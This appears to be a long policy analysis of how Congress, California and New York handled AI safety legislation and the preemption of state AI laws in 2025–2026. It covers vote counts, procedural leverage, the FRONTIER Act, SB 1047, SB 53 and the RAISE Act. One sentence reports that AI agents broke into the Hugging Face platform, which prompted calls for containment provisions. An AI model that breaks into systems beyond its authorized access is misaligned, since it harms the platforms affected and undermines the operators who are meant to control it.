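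But the chair's choices are a poor explanation for the standstill as a whole, because Thune, the majority leader, took part in the negotiations and could have brought a bill to the floor without Cruz's permission. He and Klobuchar had no text that 60 senators would support. The two sides disagreed about testing and about how much state law to override, and Trump had called the danger a hoax, so Republicans who agreed to strict terms risked angering the president for a bill he might veto. Cruz's decisions probably denied the bill its best chance of a committee vote before the election, but they are unlikely to have kept it from becoming law.

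Democrats take over the Senate committees in January 2027. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, is likely to succeed Cruz as chair, and could then refuse to schedule a preemption bill as easily as Cruz could put off a safety bill. Cruz will no longer control the committee's agenda, but he will still be able to object to unanimous consent, the only power he used against Warner and Blackburn.

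### Discharge petitions

House members cannot block a bill by objecting to it as senators can, but a few members of a narrow majority can force a vote. A discharge petition takes a bill away from a committee that has not acted on it. Normally, the committee must have had the bill for 30 legislative days (days on which the House meets) before members can file a petition. They can also file one on a special rule for debating the bill, which shortens the wait to seven days. Signatures are public, and members can withdraw theirs until the petition reaches 218. Supporters must then wait another seven legislative days before they can demand a vote.

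These petitions used to fail nearly every time. According to the Congressional Research Service, members filed 563 between 1931 and 2002, and 47, about 8 percent, got enough signatures. The House passed 19 of the measures, and two became law. These figures leave out cases in which leaders scheduled a bill, or a milder substitute, because a petition was getting close. In 2018, a petition to force votes on protecting immigrants who had come to the country as children stalled at 216 signatures after Republican leaders promised its supporters a vote on a compromise.

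In 2025 alone, at least four petitions reached 218.

| Subject and lead sponsor | Reached 218 | Republicans who signed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for new parents, Anna Paulina Luna (R) | March 2025 | about a dozen | The House defeated Johnson's attempt to block it, 206–222, and Luna then accepted a smaller change |
| Release of the Jeffrey Epstein files, Thomas Massie (R) and Ro Khanna (D) | November 2025 | 4 | The House passed it 427–1, and it became law |
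| Union rights of federal workers, Jared Golden (D) | November 2025 | 5 | The House passed it 231–195 |
| Health insurance subsidies, Hakeem Jeffries (D) | December 2025 | 4 | The House passed it 230–196 in January 2026 |

The Epstein petition shows how much a few members can do. It had exactly the 218 signatures it needed, so any of the four Republicans who signed could have sunk it by withdrawing in time. White House officials pressed at least one of them, Lauren Boebert of Colorado, but she kept her name on it. Once the vote was certain, Trump dropped his opposition. Nearly every Republican then voted for the bill, which passed the House 427 to 1 a week after it had depended on those four members. The Senate agreed to it by unanimous consent.

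Forcing a vote in the House does not guarantee that a bill becomes law, however. The petition on health insurance subsidies also depended on all four of its Republican signers, and 17 Republicans eventually voted for the bill. But the same three-year extension had already failed in the Senate in December, with 51 of the 60 votes it needed.

None of the four petitions concerned AI, but an AI bill would have needed the same number of signatures, and Republicans such as Obernolte and Moran were already sponsoring safety bills in the fall of 2026. But sponsoring a bill with Democrats is much easier than signing a petition against the Speaker, and Obernolte had a committee process to work through. The timing was also bad, because he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, just before the August recess, and it had spent few legislative days in committee by the time the House left to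 campaign.

The larger obstacle was the Democrats' disagreement over preemption. On the health insurance subsidies and the federal workers' union rights, sponsors could count on nearly every Democrat and needed only a handful of Republicans. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have needed another Republican for each Democrat who refused to sign. A safety bill without preemption might have united Democrats, but would have given Republicans less reason to sign.

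In January 2027, the discharge petition will stop being useful to a handful of dissenters. House Democrats will not need it to bring up their own bills. If Republicans hold 173 seats, they will need 45 Democrats to sign a petition to force a vote on preemption. It would also take 45 Democratic defections to defeat a party-line bill.

### Hickenlooper's letter to the candidates for leader

Senate Democrats will control the floor schedule from January. In November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat on the Commerce Committee, tried to influence that schedule by writing to the candidates for Senate Democratic leader to ask for an AI agenda.

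The timing gave him more leverage than he would have had writing to a sitting leader. Each party's senators choose their leader by secret ballot, so with 56 Democrats and two candidates, 29 votes win. A candidate has a strong reason to please an undecided colleague before the ballot and much less reason afterward. A senator who asks both candidates for the same commitment gains whichever one wins. But nobody can enforce such a promise, and colleagues with other priorities can ask for promises too.

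A leader who kept one could give an AI bill the week or more of floor time that Kennedy, Warner and Blackburn lacked in September. An objection from Paul or Cruz would then do much less damage. The bill would still need at least four Republican votes to end debate, and then Trump's signature.

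## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Between June 2025 and December 2026, supporters of preemption tried to pass it through reconciliation, then the annual defense bill, and then as an ordinary bill with a Democratic co-author. Each route gave the decision to different people. None of these attempts had produced a law by December 5, 2026, although Republicans controlled both chambers throughout and President Trump wanted one.

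### Fitting the moratorium to the Byrd rule

The House passed the moratorium by one vote on May 22, 2025. For ten years, with some exceptions, it would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems. That wording could not survive in the Senate because of the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions out of a reconciliation bill if they do not change federal spending or revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to their other effects.

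A ban on enforcing state laws neither costs nor saves the Treasury anything, so Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee was responsible for the clause, turned it into a condition on federal money. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Cruz and other senators negotiated for several weeks as they revised the House text to comply with Senate rules.

Cruz's first version of the clause, released on June 5, would have denied states their share of a $42.45 billion program for broadband in places without it if they kept enforcing their AI laws. This gave the clause some budget effect, but nobody thought Cruz's aim was to save money on broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had to judge whether the effect was merely incidental. She is a nonpartisan official whose advice on the rules senators almost always follow. On June 21 she advised that the clause could stay. Days later,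 she reportedly asked Cruz to make clear that it would not affect the older grants, and he limited it to a new $500 million fund.

| Version | Effect on state AI laws | Federal money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 22 | Ten-year ban on enforcement | None |
| Cruz, June 5 | Ten-year pause, as a condition of broadband grants | $42.45 billion, plus $500 million in new money |
| Cruz, late June | Ten-year pause, as a condition of the new money | $500 million |
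| Cruz and Blackburn, June 29 | Five-year pause, with exceptions | $500 million |

If MacDonough had ruled against the clause, Cruz would have needed 60 votes to keep it, including at least seven Democrats. For a few days in June, she therefore had more power over the moratorium than any senator, although she is not a member of Congress. After she cleared it, opponents needed a majority to remove it.

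Limiting the money at stake also weakened the moratorium. Divided evenly among 50 states, the original fund comes to about $850 million each and the new one to $10 million. California was unlikely to give up its AI laws for that amount. But opponents argued that the final wording could still endanger the older grants. The Commerce Department had allotted about $1.7 billion of that money to Missouri and $813 million to Tennessee.

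Republicans who had never thought about AI regulation cared about rural internet service. Axios (2025) reported that some objected to putting popular broadband grants at risk, while others thought their own states' AI laws were worth keeping. Cruz had created the first objection by tying the clause to broadband, but the Byrd rule had left him few alternatives.

### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

An amendment to strike the clause needed a simple majority, and a tie would defeat it, so even with all 47 Democrats in favor it needed four Republicans. By late June, there were four possible Republican votes. Josh Hawley of Missouri had said he would work with Democrats to remove the moratorium, Susan Collins of Maine and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee opposed it, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had voiced doubts.

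Cruz tried to win back Blackburn. He could write exceptions for both of her main concerns, children's safety online and musicians' rights over their voices. On Sunday, June 29, they agreed on a five-year pause. States could keep laws protecting children online and people's names, voices and likenesses, provided the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* describes the agreement as allowing some kinds of state laws.

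The condition about burdens made it unclear which laws the exceptions covered. If a state passed a child-safety law requiring chatbots to check users' ages, a developer could argue that the checks burdened AI products more than other websites. The state would not know whether it had forfeited the money until somebody ruled on the dispute. Maria Cantwell, child-safety groups and conservative activists such as Steve Bannon attacked the deal.

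By Monday evening Blackburn had abandoned the reported compromise on the moratorium. She went from that compromise to sponsoring the moratorium's removal in one day, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium. She joined Cantwell, Collins and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in an amendment to strike the whole clause, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her as saying the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law before it blocked the states.

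Sen. Marsha Blackburn had held that position before the deal too, so the deal was more of a departure for her than her withdrawal from it. She kept to that position in her 2026 bill. According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would place a duty of care on AI developers and require regular risk assessments, while its long official name includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos."

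### Why the vote was 99 to 1

After Blackburn backed out of the compromise, Cruz withdrew it and supported her amendment, acknowledging that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter." Early on July 1, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis opposed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell presented the vote as a consensus, saying "The Senate came together tonight," and defended state laws against robocalls and deepfakes.

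The tally is poor evidence of how many senators had wanted the moratorium. Suppose a senator values the moratorium at 10 units, and puts the harm from a recorded vote for it, in complaints from the governor and parents back home, at 1 unit. Voting to keep it makes sense only if there is more than a 1 in 10 chance that the senator's own vote will decide the outcome. On Sunday, with a deal in hand, the chance could have been that high for several Republicans. By early Tuesday it was close to zero, and even the moratorium's author had stopped defending it. A senator who had supported it for weeks could then vote to strike it without giving anything up.

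The bargaining beforehand is better evidence of the balance of opinion. Cruz would not have offered to halve the term and exempt laws protecting children if he had already had the votes for the full ten years. He made those concessions to one colleague, which suggests he thought her vote, and perhaps those of a few senators who would follow her, could close the gap.

Cruz said afterward that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. He had an interest in blaming one colleague for his defeat, but Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* also reports that the amended version had momentum until she withdrew her support.

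StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*, however, reported that the clause had lost virtually all support before the vote. Both accounts could be right, because much of that support may have disappeared on Monday night.

A count of the known dissenters makes Cruz's claim plausible, though "easily" is doubtful:

| Republicans voting against the compromise | Yes | No | Result |
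|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Collins | 51 | 49 | passes |
| Hawley, Collins and Johnson | 50 | 50 | passes if Vice President Vance votes yes |
| Hawley, Collins, Johnson and Blackburn | 49 | 51 | fails |

The count assumes that all 47 Democrats voted no, that no other Republican defected, and that the new text survived any further Byrd rule challenge from Democrats. In the last row, Blackburn and the other three are all pivotal, because any one of them could have saved the compromise by switching votes, though only Blackburn had agreed to it.

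### What defeated the moratorium

State officials had opposed the moratorium longest. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May 2025, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Republican leaders on June 27. Sanders later called the vote "a monumental win for Republican Governors." News From The States reported that the moratorium had grown steadily less popular with lawmakers, state officials and advocates since its introduction. The governors gave Republican senators a conservative reason to oppose Trump's wishes, because the senators could claim to be defending states' rights. But the House passed the moratorium despite the attorneys general's opposition, and Blackburn made a deal two days after the governors sent their letter.

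Pressure from child-safety groups fits the timing better. They objected to the wording of the compromise within a day of its appearance, and Blackburn gave the same objection when she abandoned it. Parents whose children had died as a result of online harms also appealed to senators. Blackburn had spent years on the Kids Online Safety Act, so criticism from these families could damage her more than it could most Republicans. Her plans to run for governor of Tennessee, which she announced five weeks later, may also have influenced her.

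The larger bill probably explains why Republican leaders gave way so quickly. Trump wanted the budget package on his desk by July 4, and leaders could lose only three Republican senators, all of whom were already going to vote no. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that removing the AI clause eliminated a sticking point for some conservatives. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene had promised to vote no if the package came back with the clause. Leaders had kept the Medicaid cuts even though they lost Tillis's vote over them, but they did not care enough about the moratorium to risk losing more votes.

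Trump does not seem to have pressed hard for it either. According to Cruz, the president called the compromise "a terrific agreement" on Monday night. Blackburn abandoned it anyway and later voted for the package.

If Senator Marsha Blackburn had not withdrawn from her compromise with Ted Cruz, Congress might well have enacted a five-year pause on state AI laws tied to a $500 million fund. Her decision was probably the most important one any individual senator made on the moratorium, but it mattered less than the headlines suggested. States with ambitious AI laws could have kept them by refusing the money, unless the wording also covered the older broadband grants. The ten-year version was probably lost before she and Cruz began to negotiate.

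### The defense bill in late 2025

Blackburn and Cantwell could force a vote because senators may offer unlimited amendments at the end of debate on a reconciliation bill. That session, known as a vote-a-rama, lasted 27 hours in 2025. Opponents have no similar opportunity with the defense authorization, because negotiators settle the final text in private.

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered using that bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were again seeking support for preemption language, most prominently House Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Trump publicly supported the effort. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump's demand that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of a patchwork of 50 state regimes.

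Much of the July coalition reassembled within days. Thirty-six attorneys general and more than 280 state legislators wrote to Congress, and two Republicans, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and Hawley, also objected. On December 2, Scalise said the defense bill was not the best place for the clause and Republicans would look for another. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The White House was working on a compromise that might have let states keep some authority.

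It is hard to name the member who stopped the preemption clause, because neither chamber voted on it and the negotiators did not publish their reasons. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), credited a "widespread and powerful" movement, but his group had campaigned against preemption and stood to benefit from that explanation.

The votes on the final bill, which left out preemption, are limited evidence of how much leverage individual legislators had. The bill passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20. About 100 representatives would have had to switch their votes to defeat it, or 18 senators if the same 77 had supported ending debate, which takes 60 votes. No individual could have credibly threatened to defeat it over AI.

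If 41 of the 47 Democratic senators had refused to end debate, they could have held up the bill. That would also have delayed a military pay raise, and some would probably have given in. Leaders decided not to find out whether enough of them would hold out. Thune and Scalise also had to consider the Republicans who disliked the clause, and they lost little by giving it up because they could try again in another bill.

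The leaders who wanted preemption were probably also the ones who dropped it. Opponents had made it politically harder to keep, but nobody had to vote on it. A member such as Hawley could therefore help persuade leaders that the clause would cause trouble, but unlike in July, he had no amendment vote in which to prove it.

### Trump's executive order of December 11

Nine days after Scalise gave up on the defense bill, Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." A president cannot override state law simply by ordering it. That takes the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a regulation that an act of Congress authorizes. The order instead directed federal agencies to make state AI laws harder to keep:

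- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered onerous.
- States on that list could lose some of the broadband money left over after construction grants.
- White House advisers were to recommend a law preempting state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, as Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, notes.

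The broadband condition resembles the one Cruz wrote in June 2025, but Congress had not agreed to it. A state that sued could point out that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition five months earlier. Courts ask whether Congress authorized the conditions an agency places on its grants, though they do not treat a rejected amendment as law.

Under the order, the legislation that advisers were to draft would not override state laws on child safety or most rules on data centers and states' own use of AI. Blackburn had insisted on an exception for children in June, and nearly every serious preemption proposal since then has included one. This exception may be her most lasting effect on the debate, although other Republicans and many governors also wanted it.

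States kept legislating. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later in December. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump had warned them not to. The order gave Republicans in Congress a reason to write a bill, but it did not win them any of the Democratic votes they would need to pass it.

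### The June 2026 draft and the FRONTIER Act

Jung, of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, argues that even with the president's support, preemption needs a bipartisan compromise. Jay Obernolte sought one and turned to Lori Trahan, a Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. Two more members from each party joined them in releasing the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026.

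In exchange for the federal safety duties described earlier, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. A question-and-answer document from Trahan's office, described by Roll Call, listed some of the affected laws. California would have lost a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized," a word the draft did not distinguish from preemption.

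Seven weeks later, the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is the part of the June draft that concerns the Commerce Department. They dropped the draft's workforce provisions and reworked the rest after hearing from researchers, companies and advocacy groups.

| Term | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws specifically regulating AI development | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
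| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The preemption clause became narrower but permanent. California's law on training-data summaries would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because Section 9 covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. The Act would probably override California's frontier safety law, and it would permanently bar states from passing similar ones. Preemption under the June draft was temporary, so its supporters would have had to win again in 2029 or 2030. Which version is worse for the states depends on how soon Congress would replace the temporary one.

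States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods.

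ARI was still dissatisfied. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would take effect immediately, while the private organizations meant to check the companies would take years to set up. The bill's text supports him on the order of events, but the setup would not necessarily take years. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their safety plans. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing the organizations, and the largest developers would have a year after the first license was issued to hire a licensed organization. Even if the department issued a license on the day it finished its rules, the hiring requirement could take effect 18 months after the states lost their authority.

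Section 9 also protects anyone who builds an AI model, although only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have federal obligations. A state could not require catastrophic-risk audits of a smaller developer even though federal law would require none. The word "new" in "new substantive obligations" also creates doubt about whether the clause covers California's law, which was already in force. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shows that the sponsors meant to displace that law, but a court might read the words differently.

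### Democrats, unions and state legislators against Trahan

Trahan was Obernolte's Democratic partner, but she could not win her party's support. Ted Lieu, who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, and Sam Liccardo, a moderate California Democrat eager for a bipartisan agreement, had both balked at preemption before the draft appeared, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. If members like these would not sign on, the sponsors had little hope of winning more liberal Democrats' votes.

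The unions' opposition was awkward for Trahan, who presented the draft as protection for workers. In an op-ed in May, she had compared the threat from AI to the closure of a Brooks Brothers factory in Haverhill, Massachusetts, where Congress had done nothing as jobs disappeared.

Trahan's critics took the dispute to her district. ARI ran ads in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state legislation. On June 17, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible asked her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A day earlier, 203 state legislators had asked Congress to take preemption out of the plan. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, a balance that would be unusual on most subjects. State legislators of both parties had a reason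 to object, because the draft would have taken away some of their power.

Trahan replied that her plan left the states to regulate discrimination, deception and harm to consumers. She and her co-sponsors kept preemption that summer but narrowed it. The narrower version won over at least one opponent, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy. The group had opposed the June draft but then endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases.

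Party pressure on her was real but limited. She co-chaired the House Democrats' messaging arm and had not ruled out seeking a higher post in the next Congress, which her Democratic colleagues would have to give her. Leaders therefore had a possible reward to offer, but she still introduced a bill that many of them disliked. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, said in the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill was "not perfect" but that Congress needed one that could pass and get the president's signature.

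Subramanyam then tried to speed it up. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, he pushed for a committee markup in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But scheduling the markup was up to Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce. Trahan's differences with her party had little chance to affect a vote because the Republican majority never held one.

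### Trahan's revision in November

In November 2026, Rep. Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would preserve stronger state laws. Her office promised the full text in the coming weeks. She said Americans were "fed up with the biggest AI companies writing their own rules."

Lawyers call this kind of federal law a floor. The July bill was a ceiling on the subjects it covered, because a state could not require more than Congress did. The July bill gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and it would have barred a state from requiring reports within 24 hours. The revision would not. Carson had complained in June that the draft turned the floor on AI legislation into a federal ceiling, and Trahan had now moved most of the way toward her critics' position on this point.

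Pressure from Massachusetts, the unions and other Democrats explains why Trahan moved in this direction but not when, since all of it existed in June and she still kept the ceiling in July. By November, Democrats had won both chambers. Until then, she had needed Republican leaders to bring her bill to the floor, and she could offer them preemption in return. In the next House, Democratic leaders will control the schedule and can pass a bill without Republican votes. House Democrats also choose their leaders in the weeks after an election, so any ambition for a higher post would have given her another reason to move then.

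Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. She may have kept her place as the bill's author by revising it herself.

The revision makes the bill easier to pass in the House but harder to enact. Obernolte wanted a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state laws, but a federal floor would let states add stricter rules. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, had also praised that version for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork." Senate Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end debate, and Trump, who has asked for one federal standard, would probably veto a bill with strict federal duties and no real preemption.

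Trahan may be willing to restore some preemption in exchange for Republican votes. If so, the stronger position is a better place to start bargaining than the July text was. The members to watch are Republicans such as Obernolte, who must decide how much uniformity to give up for federal rules, and Democrats such as Peters, who might prefer the original deal.

| Attempt | Procedure | Decisive members | Source of leverage | Outcome |
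|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, June–July 2025 | Reconciliation, with a simple majority and open amendments | Blackburn, with Hawley, Collins and possibly Johnson | Few Republican votes to spare, and the right to force a vote on an amendment | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Defense bill, November–December 2025 | Clause in a must-pass bill, negotiated in private | Scalise and Thune; no single opponent is identifiable | Control of the final text, with Democratic votes needed in the Senate | Leaders left it out |
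| Executive order, December 11, 2025 | President acting alone | None | Control of federal lawsuits and grants | In force, but cannot override state law by itself |
| June draft and FRONTIER Act, June–December 2026 | Ordinary bill in a House committee | Obernolte and Trahan as authors; Guthrie as committee chair | A bipartisan text; control of the committee's agenda | Not enacted by December 5 |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Ordinary bill, probably for the next Congress | Trahan for now; Republicans needed for 60 votes or an override later | Authorship in the incoming majority; the Senate's 60-vote rule and Trump's veto | Summary released |

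## Sponsors, term limits and governors in California and New York

California and New York each enacted a frontier safety law while Congress failed to agree on one. Democrats held such large majorities in both legislatures that neither law depended on one legislator's vote. The people with influence were the members who wrote the bills, the chairs who let them out of committee and, above all, the two governors.

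### Why the votes are rarely close

In both states a bill needs a majority of all the seats in a chamber, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote, as it does when the U.S. Senate votes to end debate.

| Chamber | Democratic seats | Votes to pass a bill | Democrats a party-line bill can lose | Votes to override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Assembly, 2024 | 62 of 80 | 41 | 21 | 54 |
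| California Senate, 2024 | 31 of 40 | 21 | 10 | 27 |
| New York Assembly, 2025 | 103 of 150 | 76 | 27 | 100 |
| New York Senate, 2025 | 41 of 63 | 32 | 9 | 42 |

Democrats had enough seats to override a veto without Republican help in every chamber except the New York Senate, where they were one short. But legislators rarely override a governor of their own party. California's legislature last did so in 1979. A governor's veto is therefore close to final, and no legislator has the leverage of the senator in Krehbiel's model who supplies the last vote for an override.

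A committee chair can stop a bill before it gets that far. In California, a bill that would cost the state more than a modest sum goes onto the appropriations committee's "suspense file." The committee later announces its decisions on all the bills in the file at once, without debate, and can reject a bill without giving a reason. The file held 315 Senate bills when Buffy Wicks, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly's committee, opened its hearing on August 15, 2024, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024).

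The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File* (2024) lists at least six bills by Senator Marie Alvarado-Gil that the committee held back and two that it passed. She had left the Democratic Party for the Republicans a week earlier. The timing looks like punishment, but the committee may have held the bills because of their cost or because Democrats already disliked them.

### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

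The most closely watched bill on the file that day was SB 1047, by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. (California calls the legislator who introduces a bill its author and uses "sponsor" for outside groups that back it. New York, like Congress, calls the legislator the sponsor.) The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test them for the ability to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing more than $500 million in damage, and be able to shut them down.

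Wiener had been making concessions for months. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division inside a state agency to oversee developers' risk assessments, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose analysis lists the trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among those with a position on the bill. For developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies still under the developer's control. In August he made further changes, largely in response to Anthropic:

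- The new division disappeared, though a smaller Board of Frontier Models remained.
- Lying to the state about safety would bring civil penalties instead of criminal ones.
- The attorney general could no longer sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat.

Wiener said the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. OpenAI opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, who represented San Francisco in Congress.

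The Senate had passed the original version 32 to 1 in May. At the end of August, the Assembly passed the amended bill and the Senate agreed to it. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the Senate vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The official record shows 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate; legislators may add or change votes afterward if the result stays the same.

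The bill received seven more Assembly votes than it needed to pass, so no single member could have defeated it. It was six votes short of the 54 needed for an override. One seat was vacant, and fifteen members did not vote. Some may have been absent for ordinary reasons, but not voting is also a quiet way to oppose a colleague's bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He wrote that it would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of large systems, though small, specialized systems that escaped those standards might be just as dangerous. He warned that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security." He accepted that there was a problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach might be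 warranted, especially if Congress did not act.

Wiener made most of his concessions to companies and fellow legislators, and Newsom then vetoed the bill. The concessions may have kept the bill from dying in Appropriations, but Wiener did not learn from them what Newsom would accept. Under California's rules, a governor can only sign or veto a policy bill as it stands.

### How SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of leading AI experts to recommend a policy. Senator Scott Wiener started 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He added safety duties in July, after the experts reported. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Wiener's office, describes the resulting bill as one that "enacts recommendations" of the governor's own working group, which would have made it awkward for Newsom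 to veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it |
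| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million in SB 1047 to $1 million in SB 53. The main duty changed more. SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a developer had been careful enough, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish a plan and follow it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) summarizes SB 53's duties as risk protocols, transparency reports and regular reports to state regulators on critical safety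 incidents.

The legislature passed SB 53 with votes from both parties in September 2025, after Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) praised its "commonsense guardrails." Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, called it the end of a "tumultuous year of negotiations."

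Newsom signed SB 53 even though it kept features he had criticized when he vetoed SB 1047. It still sorts models by computing power and doesn't consider whether they are used in high-risk settings, and its revenue test concentrates the duties even more on the largest companies. The new bill dropped the audits, the shutdown duty and the state's power to judge whether a developer had taken enough care. The simplest explanation is that Newsom cared more about the burden on the industry than about where the bill drew its threshold. He may also have trusted his experts' advice, and by then the U.S. Senate had voted to leave state AI laws in place without passing a federal law.

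SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override most of it.

### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

Democrats Alex Bores in the Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the Senate sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both chambers passed it by wide margins in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to give those protocols to the authorities, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and it prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

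Unlike Newsom, Governor Kathy Hochul could change the bill after it passed. New York governors use chapter amendments, in which the governor promises to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill amending it. Both sides settle the amendments in private. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul threatened to either replace the entire text with California's law or veto the bill. Her opening proposal matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025), and she initially treated it as her best offer. The legislators rejected it, and the talks stalled.

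Technology lobbyists had also pushed for California's text, arguing that companies needed uniform state rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The industry was using Wiener's compromise with Newsom to argue for weakening New York's bill. The sponsors won back some of what Hochul had cut, mainly on reporting safety incidents, and she signed the bill on December 19.

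| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53, Hochul's starting point | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those spending more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
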